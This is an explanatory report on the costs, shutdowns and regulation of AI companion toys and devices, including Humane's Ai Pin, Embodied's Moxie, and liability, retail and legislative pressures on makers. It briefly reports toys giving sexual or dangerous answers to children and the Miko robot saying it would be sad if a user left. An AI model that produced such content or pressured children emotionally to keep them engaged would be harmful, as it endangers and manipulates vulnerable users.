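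With a flat fee, owners who forget to cancel can subsidise the others. If 20 of 100 subscribers have stopped talking to the example speaker but still pay $10 a month, they bring in $200. A guard model for the remaining 80, if they are all middling owners, costs about $14. Moving those 80 from the small main model to the top one costs $237, most of which the $200 would cover. But the maker may prefer to keep the money, and if it did spend it this way, it would be relying on income that disappears as people notice the charge.

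Abandonment can also hide safety problems. A parent who hears a toy say something disturbing may take out the batteries and never tell the company. If the toy was a single purchase, the maker's costs fall and it never learns about the problem. A cancelled subscription might at least warn the maker, but at the rate Einav and colleagues found, the cancellation would typically come months late and without an explanation. A maker could email owners to ask why they stopped using the toy, which costs almost nothing.

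An abandoned device may also be used again, since parents pass toys on to younger siblings or sell them second-hand. The new child may then get a toy with old software and the previous child's age setting. The maker could program a device that has gone unused for a long time to install updates and ask for the new child's age before it speaks again.

For owners who never stop using the device, a maker could set aside part of the purchase price for later tests. Two dollars from each of 10,000 sales would pay to repeat the hundred test conversations described earlier at each of three model changes.

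## What happens to owners when a maker can no longer pay for the servers?

An always-on device stops answering when its maker stops paying for the servers, even if its owner still talks to it every day. Two American startups have reached that point. Embodied, which made a robot for children called Moxie, announced in December 2024 that it was closing. Humane, which made a wearable called the Ai Pin, switched off its service on 28 February 2025. These are the obvious cases to examine for whether inference costs can put a device maker out of business.

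### Humane's Ai Pin

Humane raised $230 million from investors including Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive (Nolan, 2025, *HP is acquiring parts of AI Pin startup Humane for $116 million*). Its pin attached to the wearer's clothes, took spoken questions and projected text onto the palm of a hand. The pin cost $699 plus $24 a month, and the first buyers received it in April 2024.

Reviewers panned Humane's AI Pin. Lazzaro (2025), in *The downfall of AI startup Humane*, lists complaints about failed tasks, slow and inaccurate answers, the projector and the battery. Quartz reported that Humane had hoped to ship about 100,000 pins in the first year. By August it had sold around 10,000, and buyers had returned 3,000 of them, according to Engadget's *People are returning Humane AI Pins faster than the company can sell*. From May to August, returns outnumbered sales. Humane couldn't resell the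 returned pins because of a restriction involving T-Mobile, according to The Verge, quoted in Gruber (2024).

The pin's charging case was also a fire risk. CPSC's *Humane Recalls Charge Case Accessory for Ai Pin* (2024), a notice from the US product safety regulator, covers about 10,500 cases and mentions one that overheated and melted.

In February 2025 HP agreed to pay $116 million for Humane's software and patents and hired most of its staff, but did not buy the pin business. Owners had ten days' notice of the shutdown. TechSpot (2025) reported that Humane refunded only pins shipped on or after 15 November 2024, along with the unused part of any subscription. Someone who bought a pin in April 2024 had therefore paid about $940 for ten months of use. Humane told owners that the pin would still have "offline features like battery level" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

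Inference cost explains very little of Humane's financial trouble. Even if Humane had spent the entire $24 monthly fee on inference, serving 7,000 owners would have cost $2 million a year, less than 1% of what the company had raised. The fee presumably also had to cover calls and mobile data. Humane lost far more by missing its sales target by 93,000 pins, which at list prices would have brought in $65 million, plus $27 million a year in fees.

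The complaints don't suggest that Humane was saving money by using cheaper models, either. A cheaper model could explain inaccurate answers, but it would usually have answered faster and wouldn't have drained the battery.

Inference costs may have contributed indirectly. Lazzaro argues that AI products are so expensive to develop and run that startups have to release them early, and that competition after ChatGPT's launch added to the pressure. This could help explain why Humane sold a pin that wasn't ready. But Lazzaro gives no figures for running costs, and Humane had been developing the pin for years before it had any owners to serve.

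### Embodied's Moxie

Moxie was a small blue robot with an animated face, designed to help children aged 5 to 10 practise social skills. Many of its owners had autistic children. When Moxie launched in 2020, its maker, Embodied, planned to charge $1,500 for the robot and a year of content, then $60 a month, according to Ackerman's *Meet Moxie, a Social Robot That Helps Kids With Social-Emotional Learning*. By 2024 the robot cost $799.

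Embodied's *Closing FAQs* attributes the company's closure to a failed funding round. A lead investor withdrew at the last minute, and the company couldn't find another in time. The document mentions "financial challenges" but not the price of AI models.

Some journalists blamed Embodied's closure on the cost of running language models. AppleInsider gave the cost of the cloud language model as the reason, but cited only Embodied's statement as evidence. Aftermath's *AI Company That Made Robots For Children Went Bust* observed more cautiously that such models "are not cheap to run". MIT Technology Review later reported that Embodied had struggled to make money and could no longer pay for its servers (quoted in Rowlands, 2026, *What Happens When a Kid's Robot Best Friend Dies?*). This is surely true, but it doesn't show that model costs caused the closure, because a company that has run out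 of money can't pay for servers whatever it spent the money on.

None of these accounts says how much inference cost, but a rough estimate is possible. *I Don't Want You to Die* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports that Moxie had more than 4 million conversations with tens of thousands of families after 2020. If each was like the middling owner's twenty-turn conversation with the example speaker, all of them would cost about $350,000 with the small model or $750,000 with the top one, at late-2026 prices.

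The best models were much more expensive when Embodied was operating. At its launch in March 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 cost $30 per million input tokens. At that price, the input alone for 4 million conversations would have cost $4.8 million. GPT-3.5 Turbo was then about $2 per million tokens, which would have brought the total to about $320,000. The true figure was probably well below $4.8 million, because prices soon fell and Moxie's early activities relied heavily on prepared content. The robot also acted tired and went to sleep if a child tried to do too much at once, which would have limited the bill for heavy users.

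Wages were probably a larger expense. In 2020 Embodied had 20 people working on content. At the $10,000 a month assumed earlier for Rabbit's employees, they would have cost $2.4 million a year, or nearly $10 million over four years, not counting engineers.

Parents also seem to have been willing to cover the cost of inference. After the announcement, some proposed subscription fees "far above" anything Embodied had considered, according to a statement by its chief executive, Paolo Pirjanian, reported in Popular Science's *‘I love you… goodbye’*. A separate company now says it has acquired the rights to Moxie and is gradually reactivating old robots for $39 a month. That is almost 15 times the $2.65 that inference costs for the middling owner with the small model. The rest has to pay for staff, development and profit, which suggests that inference is a fairly small part of the cost of keeping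 a robot like Moxie running.

### How families found out

Embodied told owners by email and on its website that Moxie would probably stop working "within days". It offered no refunds, but said it would try to give priority to purchases from the last 30 days if somebody bought the company or its assets. Parents who had taken out a loan to buy the robot would have to take up their remaining payments with the lender. The company's terms allowed it to end the service at any time, and it described the warning as a courtesy.

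Embodied included a letter to help parents explain the closure to their children. Even so, *Rip Moxie* (Cagiltay, Jonas and colleagues, 2026), a study of the company's messages and owners' online reactions, concluded that the emotional and technical work of ending the relationship fell to parents. Rowlands quotes a post from one parent who hoped for "a couple days to say goodbye".

The robot was also poorly prepared for the shutdown. In a video described by Popular Science, an owner asked Moxie whether to keep it on a shelf afterward. Moxie answered that it liked the idea because they could "keep chatting and have fun together". A six-year-old could take that as a promise, though an adult may find it touching. Adding a few sentences about the closure to the robot's instructions might have prevented that answer at almost no cost.

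Embodied ended up keeping the servers running for about eight weeks, until late January. Families welcomed the extra time, but they had already said goodbye, believing the robot might stop working at any moment.

### Running Moxie at home

Embodied said in its closing notice that nobody could replicate Moxie's cloud services locally. Members of its former technical team then developed OpenMoxie, a program that runs on an owner's computer and does much of what Embodied's servers did. According to Techdirt's *Embodied Is Actually Trying To Release ‘Moxie’ Robots*, the company also promised to release the code and documentation developers would need.

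Owners had little time to switch to OpenMoxie, which came out on 17 January 2025, because the servers were due to close by 30 January. Before then, each robot had to download an update that could take an hour. In *Moxie Christmas Miracle*, a forum thread started by Chris, one owner reported that the update kept reaching 10% and returning to zero, and another couldn't connect the robot to Wi-Fi at all. Six Degrees of Robotics' *What Happens When Robots Die?* suggests that many owners may have missed the deadline.

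The setup is easy for a programmer but daunting for most other people. DeSciL's *OpenMoxie*, a copy of the project's code and instructions, tells owners to install a program called Docker, type commands into a terminal and open a paid account with OpenAI. The robot keeps its daily missions and reading activities but loses several newer activities.

OpenMoxie sends the child's speech to OpenAI for transcription and a reply rather than running a language model at home, so the parent takes over Embodied's inference bill. At late-2026 prices, transcription and the small language model would cost about 49 cents a month for a child who talks for 11 minutes a day, assuming the robot produces its own voice.

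The parent also takes over the company's responsibility for safety. Embodied planned in 2020 for Moxie to detect risky topics, such as bullying, and alert parents through an app. OpenMoxie has no parent app. In *OpenMoxie Release*, the letter that accompanied the program, Embodied makes no promises about security and leaves owners to check that they comply with the law. Yang and colleagues dismiss the project as damage control. That seems harsh on people who built it while their company was collapsing, but they are right that it left families with a problem the company had created.

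### Why a failing maker is a safety problem

A maker that is short of money may neglect safety well before it turns off the servers. Testing new models, reading reports of bad answers and fixing security holes are easier to cut, because owners can't see whether anybody still does them, whereas they notice immediately when a device stops responding. By the time Embodied sent its January letter, it had no customer support, although children could still talk to its robot, Moxie. A parent who heard Moxie say something alarming that month may have had nobody at the company to tell.

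Poor upkeep can expose many private conversations. In October 2026 a security researcher gained access to 13 million conversations from 68,000 companion robots, according to TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026). The maker, Energize Lab, was still in business. If a similar flaw were found after a company had dismissed its engineers, there might be nobody left to fix it.

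Physical hazards can also outlast the maker. Since June 2025, the CPSC has told anyone who still has Humane's charging case to destroy and discard it, because the company is no longer in business and can't provide a remedy.

The recordings may also end up with a company the owner never chose. Embodied said it would delete personal data when it dissolved, but that a buyer of the company would receive the data and decide how to use it under its own privacy policy. The data is sensitive because the robot, Moxie, was designed to talk to children about their feelings. The company now reactivating Moxies says it received none of this data, which protects the children's privacy but means a reactivated robot will have no record of them.

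Owners can lose their data when a maker shuts down its servers. Digital Trends reported that Humane planned to erase all customer data when it switched off its servers, so owners had ten days to download their photographs and notes. Anyone in hospital or on a long holiday during that time could have lost them.

Users can also become attached to a companion and grieve when it disappears. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) examined online communities of people with AI companions, some of whom described grief comparable to losing a person. It found that no platform had deliberately designed a way for the relationship to end.

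Less is known about children. Yang and colleagues showed 72 American adults a four-minute video of children upset about losing Moxie, then asked who was responsible. The adults most often named the company, but many also mentioned parents, developers, marketers or the government. They split almost evenly on whether such a service should have to continue. Some who opposed this worried about encouraging unhealthy dependence on the robot.

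The researchers chose the clips because the children were distressed, and families are more likely to post a tearful goodbye than an indifferent one. Neither Yang's survey nor Cagiltay's study followed the children afterwards, so it isn't clear how many were badly affected or for how long. But a companion that a child talks to every day shouldn't disappear at a few days' notice, even if most children would recover quickly.

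### What the law requires

American law doesn't set a minimum life for connected devices in general. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that misleads buyers or causes them substantial harm they can't avoid, and it has suggested that ending support too early could qualify.

The closest precedent is the Revolv hub, a $300 device for controlling lights and appliances. Nest Labs, which had bought the hub's maker, shut down its servers in 2016, about 18 months after the last sales. The FTC investigated, then ended its inquiry with a closing letter and no formal action, partly because Nest had refunded customers, according to Consumer Reports' *Should Humane's Asset Sale Orphan an IoT Device?* (2025). A closing letter doesn't bind anyone else, and a bankrupt startup can't afford to refund customers as Nest did.

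In November 2024 the FTC published a staff survey of 184 smart products. The makers of nearly 89% of them didn't say on the product's web page how long they would provide software updates. The staff warned that it could be deceptive to sell a device for certain features and then fail to provide the updates those features need.

HP's deal with Humane also raises the question of whether a buyer inherits these obligations. A company that merges with another generally takes on its debts and duties, but one that buys only the assets may not. Consumer Reports argues that HP should have refunded everyone anyway, because it acquired the pin's operating system, hired Humane's leaders and left almost nothing of the company behind. It estimates that refunds for 8,000 pins would have cost $5.6 million, about 5% of what HP paid in the deal. The argument is reasonable, but no court has tested it in this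 case, and the way HP structured the deal gives it a good defence.

Other rules focus on disclosure and security. Since April 2024, UK law has required makers of connected products to publish a minimum period for security updates. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will generally require at least five years of security support, or less if the product isn't expected to be in use that long. Its main requirements are due to apply from December 2027. In Massachusetts, bills introduced in 2025 would require companies to disclose how long they will support connected devices and to warn owners before support ends.

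None of these measures guarantees that a companion will keep talking. A maker could send out every security update it had promised and still switch off the language model. Yang and colleagues found in 2025 that no jurisdiction had passed a right-to-repair law covering companion robots.

### Money set aside for the servers

A maker could put part of each device's price into a fund that keeps the service running for a few months if the company fails. For the example speaker with the small model, inference costs an average of $3.59 a month per owner across the earlier mix of 60 light, 30 middling and 10 heavy owners. Three months would therefore cost about $11 a device, and a year about $43. With the top model, the figures are $24 and $95.

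The fund should also pay for safeguards and an engineer to maintain the system. Over three months, a guard model adds about $1.30 per device, and one engineer at $10,000 a month adds $3 per device if the company sold 10,000 of them. The total, roughly $15 per device, is less than 2% of Moxie's price but about half the price of a $29 toy. Owners who have stopped using the device add no costs, so the money might last longer than planned, though those who remain probably include the heaviest users.

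An independent trustee would have to hold the money. If it stayed in the maker's own bank account, the company could spend it in an emergency, and creditors could claim whatever was left.

A fund like this mainly helps by giving families a definite last day, so they would have time to download recordings, prepare a child and look for another provider. It can't keep a robot going for years. Because the fund grows with each sale, a company that fails early has less money set aside but also fewer owners to serve.

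### A published support period

Keeping a promise such as "service guaranteed until December 2029" can be expensive, though printing it on a box costs almost nothing. With the small model, two years of service for the same mix of owners costs about $86 a device if nobody stops using theirs. A company selling a $29 toy without a subscription would therefore have to promise a short period of service or bet on children losing interest. Parents could at least see which toys came with a short promise.

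A promise to support a device until a published date works best against companies that can afford to continue but would rather not, because it gives owners and regulators a specific commitment to enforce. Wealthy companies sometimes compensate owners without one. When Amazon ended service for one version of its Astro robot in 2024, it refunded the $2,350 price and added a $300 credit. A published date would have done much less for Moxie's owners, because Embodied didn't have the money to keep the promise or pay compensation for breaking it. The promise is therefore more useful if a fund backs at least part of the support period.

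### Software that owners can run themselves

Releasing the software is cheap for the maker if it prepares in advance. Embodied's former team had OpenMoxie ready about six weeks after the company announced its closure. Three engineers each paid $10,000 a month would cost $45,000 over that time, or $4.50 a device for a company that had sold 10,000. A maker could do the work before launch and leave the code with a third party instructed to publish it if the company closes. Owners then wouldn't have to rush to install an update before the servers shut down.

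The release should include the safeguards too. A guard model and default instructions for talking to children would together add less than 20 cents to the 49-cent monthly bill estimated above. But someone would still have to update the software when OpenAI retires a model, and volunteers may lose interest just as owners do. Parents who can't manage the installation might pay a hobbyist to run it for them, which would put their child's conversations on a stranger's computer.

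Some features could avoid the problem by working without a server. Several people in Yang's survey suggested that companion robots should keep basic functions working offline. A full language model on the robot would raise its price and bring the limitations of small models discussed earlier, but recorded stories, simple games and a proper goodbye need very little computing. Embodied told Ackerman in 2020 that 90% of Moxie's processing took place on the robot, but four years later none of its interactive features could work without the cloud.

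## What makes a maker spend on safety anyway?

A maker that skips safeguards saves money until something goes wrong. It may then have to pay damages, or lose its model provider, its retailers or its right to sell. The threat of these losses can outweigh the few dollars a month it would save on inference, but only if the maker has enough to lose.

### When a safeguard pays for itself

Suppose each device has a one-in-a-million chance each year of causing harm that costs its maker $10 million in damages, such as a child's death after dangerous advice. The expected damages are $10 per device per year. A safeguard that costs $3 per device per year and removes the danger saves the maker $7, so even a maker that cares only about profit should install it.

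Now suppose the maker has only $1 million. A court can order it to pay $10 million, but it will go bankrupt after paying the first million. Its expected loss is only $1 per device, so it skips the $3 safeguard, even though the danger to the child is the same. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, analysed this in a 1986 article, "The Judgment Proof Problem". A company is judgment-proof if it can't pay what a court orders.

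The result also depends on the legal rule. Let p be the yearly chance of harm without the safeguard, r the share of that chance the safeguard removes, H the damages, A the maker's assets and s the safeguard's yearly cost. The safeguard is worth having if rpH is more than s. If the maker has to pay for any harm, however careful it was (strict liability), it installs the safeguard only if

rp × (the smaller of A and H) > s.

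If the maker pays only when it was careless (negligence), installing the safeguard frees it from all liability. The r then drops out of the maker's calculation:

p × (the smaller of A and H) > s.

For example, a $3 safeguard that halves the danger and so prevents $5 of expected harm is worth having. Under strict liability, a maker will install it only if it has more than $6 million in assets, but under negligence $3 million is enough. Negligence can therefore make a fairly poor company more careful than strict liability would, if courts can tell what a careful company would have done.

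The guard model in the earlier example costs $2.16 a year for an owner with moderate use. If it eliminated the one-in-a-million danger, it would pay for itself for any maker with more than $2.16 million to lose. But nobody has measured the actual danger. If it were one in ten million, the guard would prevent only $1 of expected damages, and even Amazon would have no financial reason to add it.

A small maker is also unlikely to learn about a rare danger from experience. If each device has a one-in-a-million chance of causing an accident in a given year, a maker with 10,000 devices has a 99% chance of seeing no accidents that year, and may conclude that its device is safe. A company with 5 million devices should expect about five.

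### Why buyers don't pay more for a safer toy

Makers would need less pressure from courts if customers paid extra for safety, but a parent in a shop can't tell whether a bear has a guard model. A year of ownership may not help either. If the bear has never said anything dangerous, it may have good safeguards, or the child may never have asked a question that would test them.

George Akerlof's 1970 article on used cars, "The Market for 'Lemons'", explains how good products can disappear from a market when buyers can't tell them from bad ones. Suppose parents would pay $10 more for a toy they knew was safe, and every maker claims its toy is safe. If half the claims are true, parents will pay only $5 more. A careful maker spends $3 on the safeguard and keeps $2, while a careless one keeps all $5. Some careful makers then drop the safeguard, which makes the claim worth less. Once fewer than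 30% of the toys are safe, the remaining careful makers lose money on the safeguard.

With a reliable independent test, the careful maker could charge the full $10 and the careless one could charge nothing extra. The careful maker would gain $7 a toy, less the cost of the test. But the label has to cover the kind of safety parents would pay extra for. *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026) quotes a statement from Miko that its robot has a kidSAFE+ COPPA certification and beats leading general-purpose AI models in the company's own child-safety tests. The certification concerns children's privacy, and parents can't check the company's tests.

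PIRG's tests are more useful because Miko doesn't control them. In 2025, the Miko 3 robot told a researcher it would be very sad if he left. A year later, PIRG's researchers found it less likely to protest when someone said goodbye, and noted that parents could turn its chatbot off. The company may have had other reasons for these changes, but it now cites PIRG's 2026 report in its defence, so it evidently cares about the result.

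A test can also go out of date as soon as the maker switches models. A useful label would have to name the model and instructions that the testers used, and expire when either changed.

### Retailers and model providers

Soon after PIRG published its tests in November 2026, Amazon, Walmart and Macy's pulled the products it had flagged, according to *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* (Belsky, 2026). *Major retailers pull AI toys for children amid concerns* (Wingfield, 2026) names GoLabs' panda and Alilo's bunny, the two toys that had given sexual or dangerous answers most freely.

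In a letter on 23 November, over 155 organisations and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling AI toys, as Verghese (2026) announced in *Amazon, eBay AI Toy Sales Must Stop, Says Global Coalition*. The letter asked the companies to suspend sales until the toys were shown to be safe and to offer refunds to existing buyers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Child Safety Groups Urge Amazon, eBay to Stop AI Toys* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report.

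By 2 December, Amazon was far along in removing most AI toys for children from its American and Canadian sites (Tangermann, 2026, *Amazon Removing AI-Powered Toys After Series of “Chucky”-Like Incidents*). Amazon told PIRG that brands must now get approval before selling such toys and meet extra safety and privacy requirements. Two days later, eBay said it would remove these toys worldwide (Verghese, 2026, *Breaking News*).

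The letter may not have been the main cause. PIRG and NBC News had just published embarrassing test results, and KQED's *Amazon Unlists Most AI Chatbot Toys Over Child Safety Concerns* points out that California was about to ban the toys anyway. Amazon also gave up little, because campaigners had found only about 50 AI toys on its American site.

The risk of losing a retailer can justify spending on safety even when the risk of lawsuits doesn't. Suppose a start-up sells 10,000 toys a year, keeps $40 on each, and makes half its sales before Christmas. A guard model for 10,000 owners with moderate use costs $21,600 a year. In the earlier example, a maker with $1 million has expected damages of $10,000 a year across 10,000 devices, so lawsuits alone don't justify the guard. But if losing a retailer made the start-up miss its Christmas sales, it would lose $200,000. The guard pays for itself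 if it lowers the chance of that by 11 percentage points.

This works only if the retailer treats safer toys better. Amazon removed Miko's products along with Alilo's, although Miko had improved and Alilo's bunny had failed PIRG's tests two years running. If a retailer removes every AI toy regardless of what its maker does, the maker has no reason to pay for the guard. Amazon's approval scheme could restore that reason, but Fairplay complained that it was unclear how the scheme would work. Walmart says it blocks children's connected toys that don't meet its certification requirements, but those requirements didn't keep out the toy it had to withdraw.

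A model provider that suspends a toy maker's access can stop its toys from working as well as from selling. OpenAI suspended FoloToy before the toy maker withdrew and repaired its bear. But a provider can only suspend customers it can identify, and a maker that runs an open-weight model on its own servers has no model provider that could cut it off.

### Insurers

An insurer can make a careless company pay for risks in advance by charging more to cover a toy without safeguards, or it can refuse to cover an untested one. Shavell's article explains why the companies that most need this pressure tend not to buy insurance. If a maker has $1 million and owes an injured family $10 million, it gains little from a policy that pays the other $9 million, because it would never have paid that money itself.

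Retailers can require insurance. Amazon tells marketplace sellers to carry at least $1 million of liability cover once their sales pass $10,000 in a month. In the example, that isn't enough to make the maker install the $3 safeguard. An insurer that pays at most $1 million has the same $1 expected loss per device as the poor maker, so it would cut the premium by only $1 for installing the safeguard. With a $10 million limit, it could cut the premium by nearly $10, and the maker would install it.

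General liability policies may not cover harm from what a toy says. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm arising from generative AI. A maker that can't get cover may become more careful, or may carry on uninsured. None of the California laws described below requires makers to have insurance.

### Lawsuits over chatbots

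The largest cases so far concern chatbots on phones and computers. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in 2024 after forming a romantic attachment to a chatbot on Character.AI. His mother sued Character.AI and Google, which had close ties to the company. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case proceed, treating the app as a product for claims about its design. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle this case and several others on undisclosed terms.

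Parents of another teenager, Adam Raine, sued OpenAI in August 2025 over his suicide.

OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, and Character.AI stopped under-18s from holding open-ended conversations that November. Families were suing both companies at the time, but politicians and journalists were also pressing them, so the changes can't be attributed to the lawsuits alone. Character.AI gave up a whole group of users, which a company is unlikely to do to save on inference.

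The cases settled without a published amount or a final ruling, so other makers, such as a pendant company, can't tell whether to plan for damages of $100,000 or $10 million. Nobody seems to have won a comparable case over a talking toy or pendant.

The Florida judge also let the family pursue a claim that Google had supplied a component of the product. If other courts agree, a family hurt by a bankrupt toy company's bear could try to recover damages from the company that supplied its language model. Providers would then have a financial reason to set stricter requirements for toy makers before giving them access.

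### California's companion chatbot laws

California's companion chatbot act, known as SB 243, has applied since January 2026. The text, in LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2025), defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs. Its operator has to:

- tell users that it is artificial if a reasonable person might think otherwise;
- maintain and publish a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, including referrals to a crisis service;
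- remind users it knows to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break.

Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. Without the fees, few lawyers would take on a $1,000 case. New York passed a companion chatbot law with similar provisions earlier in 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025).

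SB 243 exempts a stand-alone smart speaker if it doesn't sustain a relationship across conversations and isn't likely to provoke an emotional response. A speaker that sets timers is clearly exempt, but one that remembers its owner's divorce and asks how they are feeling probably isn't. A maker can therefore stay exempt by leaving out long-term memory, which also saves a little on inference.

A second act, Adam's Law, replaces the duties towards minors with much stricter ones. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) starts most of the new duties on 1 July 2027 but gives no separate date for deleting the old ones. New California laws usually take effect on 1 January, so the three-hour reminder may lapse for six months.

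From July, an operator must assess the risks to children before it releases a new or substantially modified chatbot, and take reasonable steps to reduce those risks. A modification is substantial if it materially changes how the chatbot functions or performs. Moving a companion to a cheaper language model would probably count, so the cost of switching would include a new risk assessment.

Adam's Law also sets default limits for children, which only a parent can change. Conversations can last at most an hour each and two hours a day in total. Long-term memory and push notifications are off. Even the heavy owner in the speaker example, who has three 34-minute conversations a day, would stay within both time limits. The chatbot also mustn't discourage children from taking breaks or ask for purchases to keep the relationship going.

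An operator that doesn't want to check ages can apply the child protections to everyone. For a pendant maker, this could be the cheapest way to comply, and the two-hour limit would also cut the cost of serving its heaviest users.

Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Children who suffer actual harm, or their parents, can sue for damages under the main safety provisions.

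### Temporary bans on chatbot toys

California has also banned the sale of toys that contain companion chatbots. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026), covers toys for children under 16 and expires on 1 January 2031. Giella reports that the ban takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it will last four years. An earlier version covered children under 18, according to an analysis for a California State Assembly committee. Sellers face the same lawsuits as under SB 243, so a seller of 1,000 banned toys could owe at least $1 million if every buyer proved an injury.

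The ban covers making and selling toys but doesn't require anyone to switch off the ones children already have. It appears to stop a parent from selling an old AI bear second-hand. A maker might also argue that a toy with no memory can't sustain a relationship and so isn't a companion. Accepting that argument would favor toys with short memories like the 2025 Miko 3, whose short memory made it safer in some ways but also made it miss some problems.

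New York's five-year ban on AI chatbot toys for children aged 12 and younger starts on 22 February 2027. Penalties can reach $15,000 a day for each violation, according to *Hochul signs five-year ban on AI chatbot toys in New York* (2026). The article describes the banned toys as having built-in, internet-connected chatbots. If the law covers only those toys, it would not apply to a toy that runs its model entirely on its own chip. Makers might then move to the small, compressed models whose safety training is most fragile.

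### American privacy law for children

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) requires a company that runs an online service for children under 13, including a connected toy, to tell parents what it collects and get their verifiable consent. The company doesn't need consent to use a recording of a child's voice to carry out a request if it deletes the recording immediately afterward. A toy that keeps recordings to remember the child doesn't qualify for this exception.

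COPPA doesn't regulate what a toy says, so a maker could get parental consent and protect every recording, yet still sell a teddy bear that tells a child where to find matches.

Two cases show how differently the law affects rich and poor companies. In 2023 Amazon agreed to pay $25 million over claims that it had kept children's Alexa recordings for too long. That is about two hours of Amazon's operating income at its mid-2026 rate. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission accused Apitor, a Chinese maker of robot toys, of letting another company collect children's locations without their parents' consent. Apitor agreed to a $500,000 penalty, but the settlement suspended the penalty because Apitor couldn't pay.

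### The EU's new liability rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. The damage can include medically recognised psychological harm as well as physical injury.

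A maker remains responsible for defects it introduces through later updates, so it could be liable if it switched a companion to a cheaper model that turned out to be dangerous. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume that its product was defective if it refuses.

It is less clear whether bad advice makes a talking product defective. In 2021 the EU's top court considered an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when the author had meant minutes. A reader suffered a toxic reaction, but the court ruled that the wrong advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. A toy company could argue that its bear's answers are also just information. A family could reply that the bear's software generates its answers, so a dangerous answer is a malfunction. The family's argument seems stronger, but courts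 have yet to decide.

The directive imposes strict liability, so the judgment-proof problem applies in full. It doesn't require makers to carry insurance, but it does let injured people claim against other companies. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, they can claim against the importer or the manufacturer's European representative. If there is neither, they can claim against the warehouse company that packed and sent the toy.

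A separate Toy Safety Regulation will apply from August 2030. It requires makers to consider children's mental health when they assess a toy's risks and to give each toy a digital record that customs officers can check. Until then, toys sold in Europe come under older rules that lawmakers wrote before toys could hold unscripted conversations.

### A start-up, a platform and an anonymous seller

These pressures affect makers very differently:

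| Pressure | Start-up with $1 million | Large platform | Anonymous marketplace seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| A $10 million court award | Pays a tenth of it and closes | Pays in full | Probably never appears in court |
| Removal by a retailer | May lose most of its sales | Has other products and often its own shop | Opens another account |
| Suspension by a model provider | Has to find and test another model | Often owns its model | Opens another account or uses an open-weight model |
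| Bad publicity | May lose customers and investors | May lose sales of other products | Changes its name |

Large platforms have the most to lose and can spread the cost of safeguards over millions of devices. They can't plausibly claim that safeguards aren't worth the money, though that doesn't guarantee the safeguards will be good.

The start-up has little to lose in court but a lot to lose in sales. It may also respond better to fines for missing safeguards than to damages after an accident. A $3 safeguard for 10,000 devices costs it $30,000 a year. If an inspector had a 3% chance each year of catching it without the safeguard and could fine it its whole $1 million, the expected fine would equal that cost. Expected damages for a one-in-a-million accident are only a third as much. The fine works better because inspectors can find a missing safeguard in any year, before a child gets hurt.

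Almost nothing directly pushes an anonymous seller to spend on safety. Bot Mutiny describes a plush bunny that Amazon removed after a child safety group found it giving a disturbing answer about touching. The toy was back 48 hours later under a different retailer, and Amazon removed it again.

When a seller can't be held responsible, the practical answer is to make someone else responsible. In *Bolger v. Amazon*, a California case from 2020, a replacement laptop battery exploded and severely burned a woman. The seller, a Hong Kong company, never appeared in court. The appeal court held that Amazon itself could be strictly liable, partly because it had stored the battery and taken the payment. Courts in some other states have disagreed. Where Amazon is liable, it has the same reason to check an unknown seller's toy as its own speaker.

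### Do safety rules drive out small, careful makers?

A rule that costs every company the same amount hurts small ones most. If the law required the $300,000 testing programme from the earlier example, a company with 5,000 devices would pay $60 per device and might close even if it was careful. That would leave the market to large platforms that can afford the testing and anonymous sellers that ignore the law.

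The model of care suggests that this objection applies to expensive requirements but not to cheap ones. If each device causes $10 of expected harm a year, 5,000 devices cause $50,000, so a $300,000 programme would cost six times the most it could prevent in a year. But a hundred hour-long test conversations cost about $5,000, or $1 a device, and would be worthwhile if they prevented a tenth of a year's expected harm. A company that can't afford these tests is selling its toy for less than its full cost, and the families who buy it bear the rest as harm.

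Adam's Law partly follows this logic. Every operator that admits children has to assess the risks, but companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue don't need independent audits until 2032. That threshold is so high that a company could sell 3.8 million pendants a year at $129 and still not need an audit until then. A threshold based on the number of users would match the risk better, because the harm depends on how many people talk to the device, not on what they paid.

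Small makers could also share the cost of testing. A model provider, or a supplier of ready-made electronics for talking toys, could test one combination of model, instructions and guard and sell it to fifty toy companies. Split evenly, a $300,000 testing bill would come to $6,000 per company, though each would still have to test its own changes.

The objection is strongest against the temporary bans, because a maker can't sell a banned toy, however carefully it is made. The Reason Foundation's testimony against the California bill, *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* (2026), argues that the ban is too broad and discourages investment. The Toy Association, an industry group, also opposes such bans and would rather governments study the toys, according to The Dispute Index's *AI chatbot toy ban* (2026). Steve Padilla, the California senator who introduced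 the bill, replies that the pause gives the state time to write proper safety standards.

Padilla's argument is reasonable given how badly some of the toys did, but it depends on the state using the time to set standards. A large company can sell other things until 2031, but a start-up whose only product is a well-tested bear will have to sell it elsewhere or close. Without published standards, the start-up also can't show investors what the bear would need to pass.
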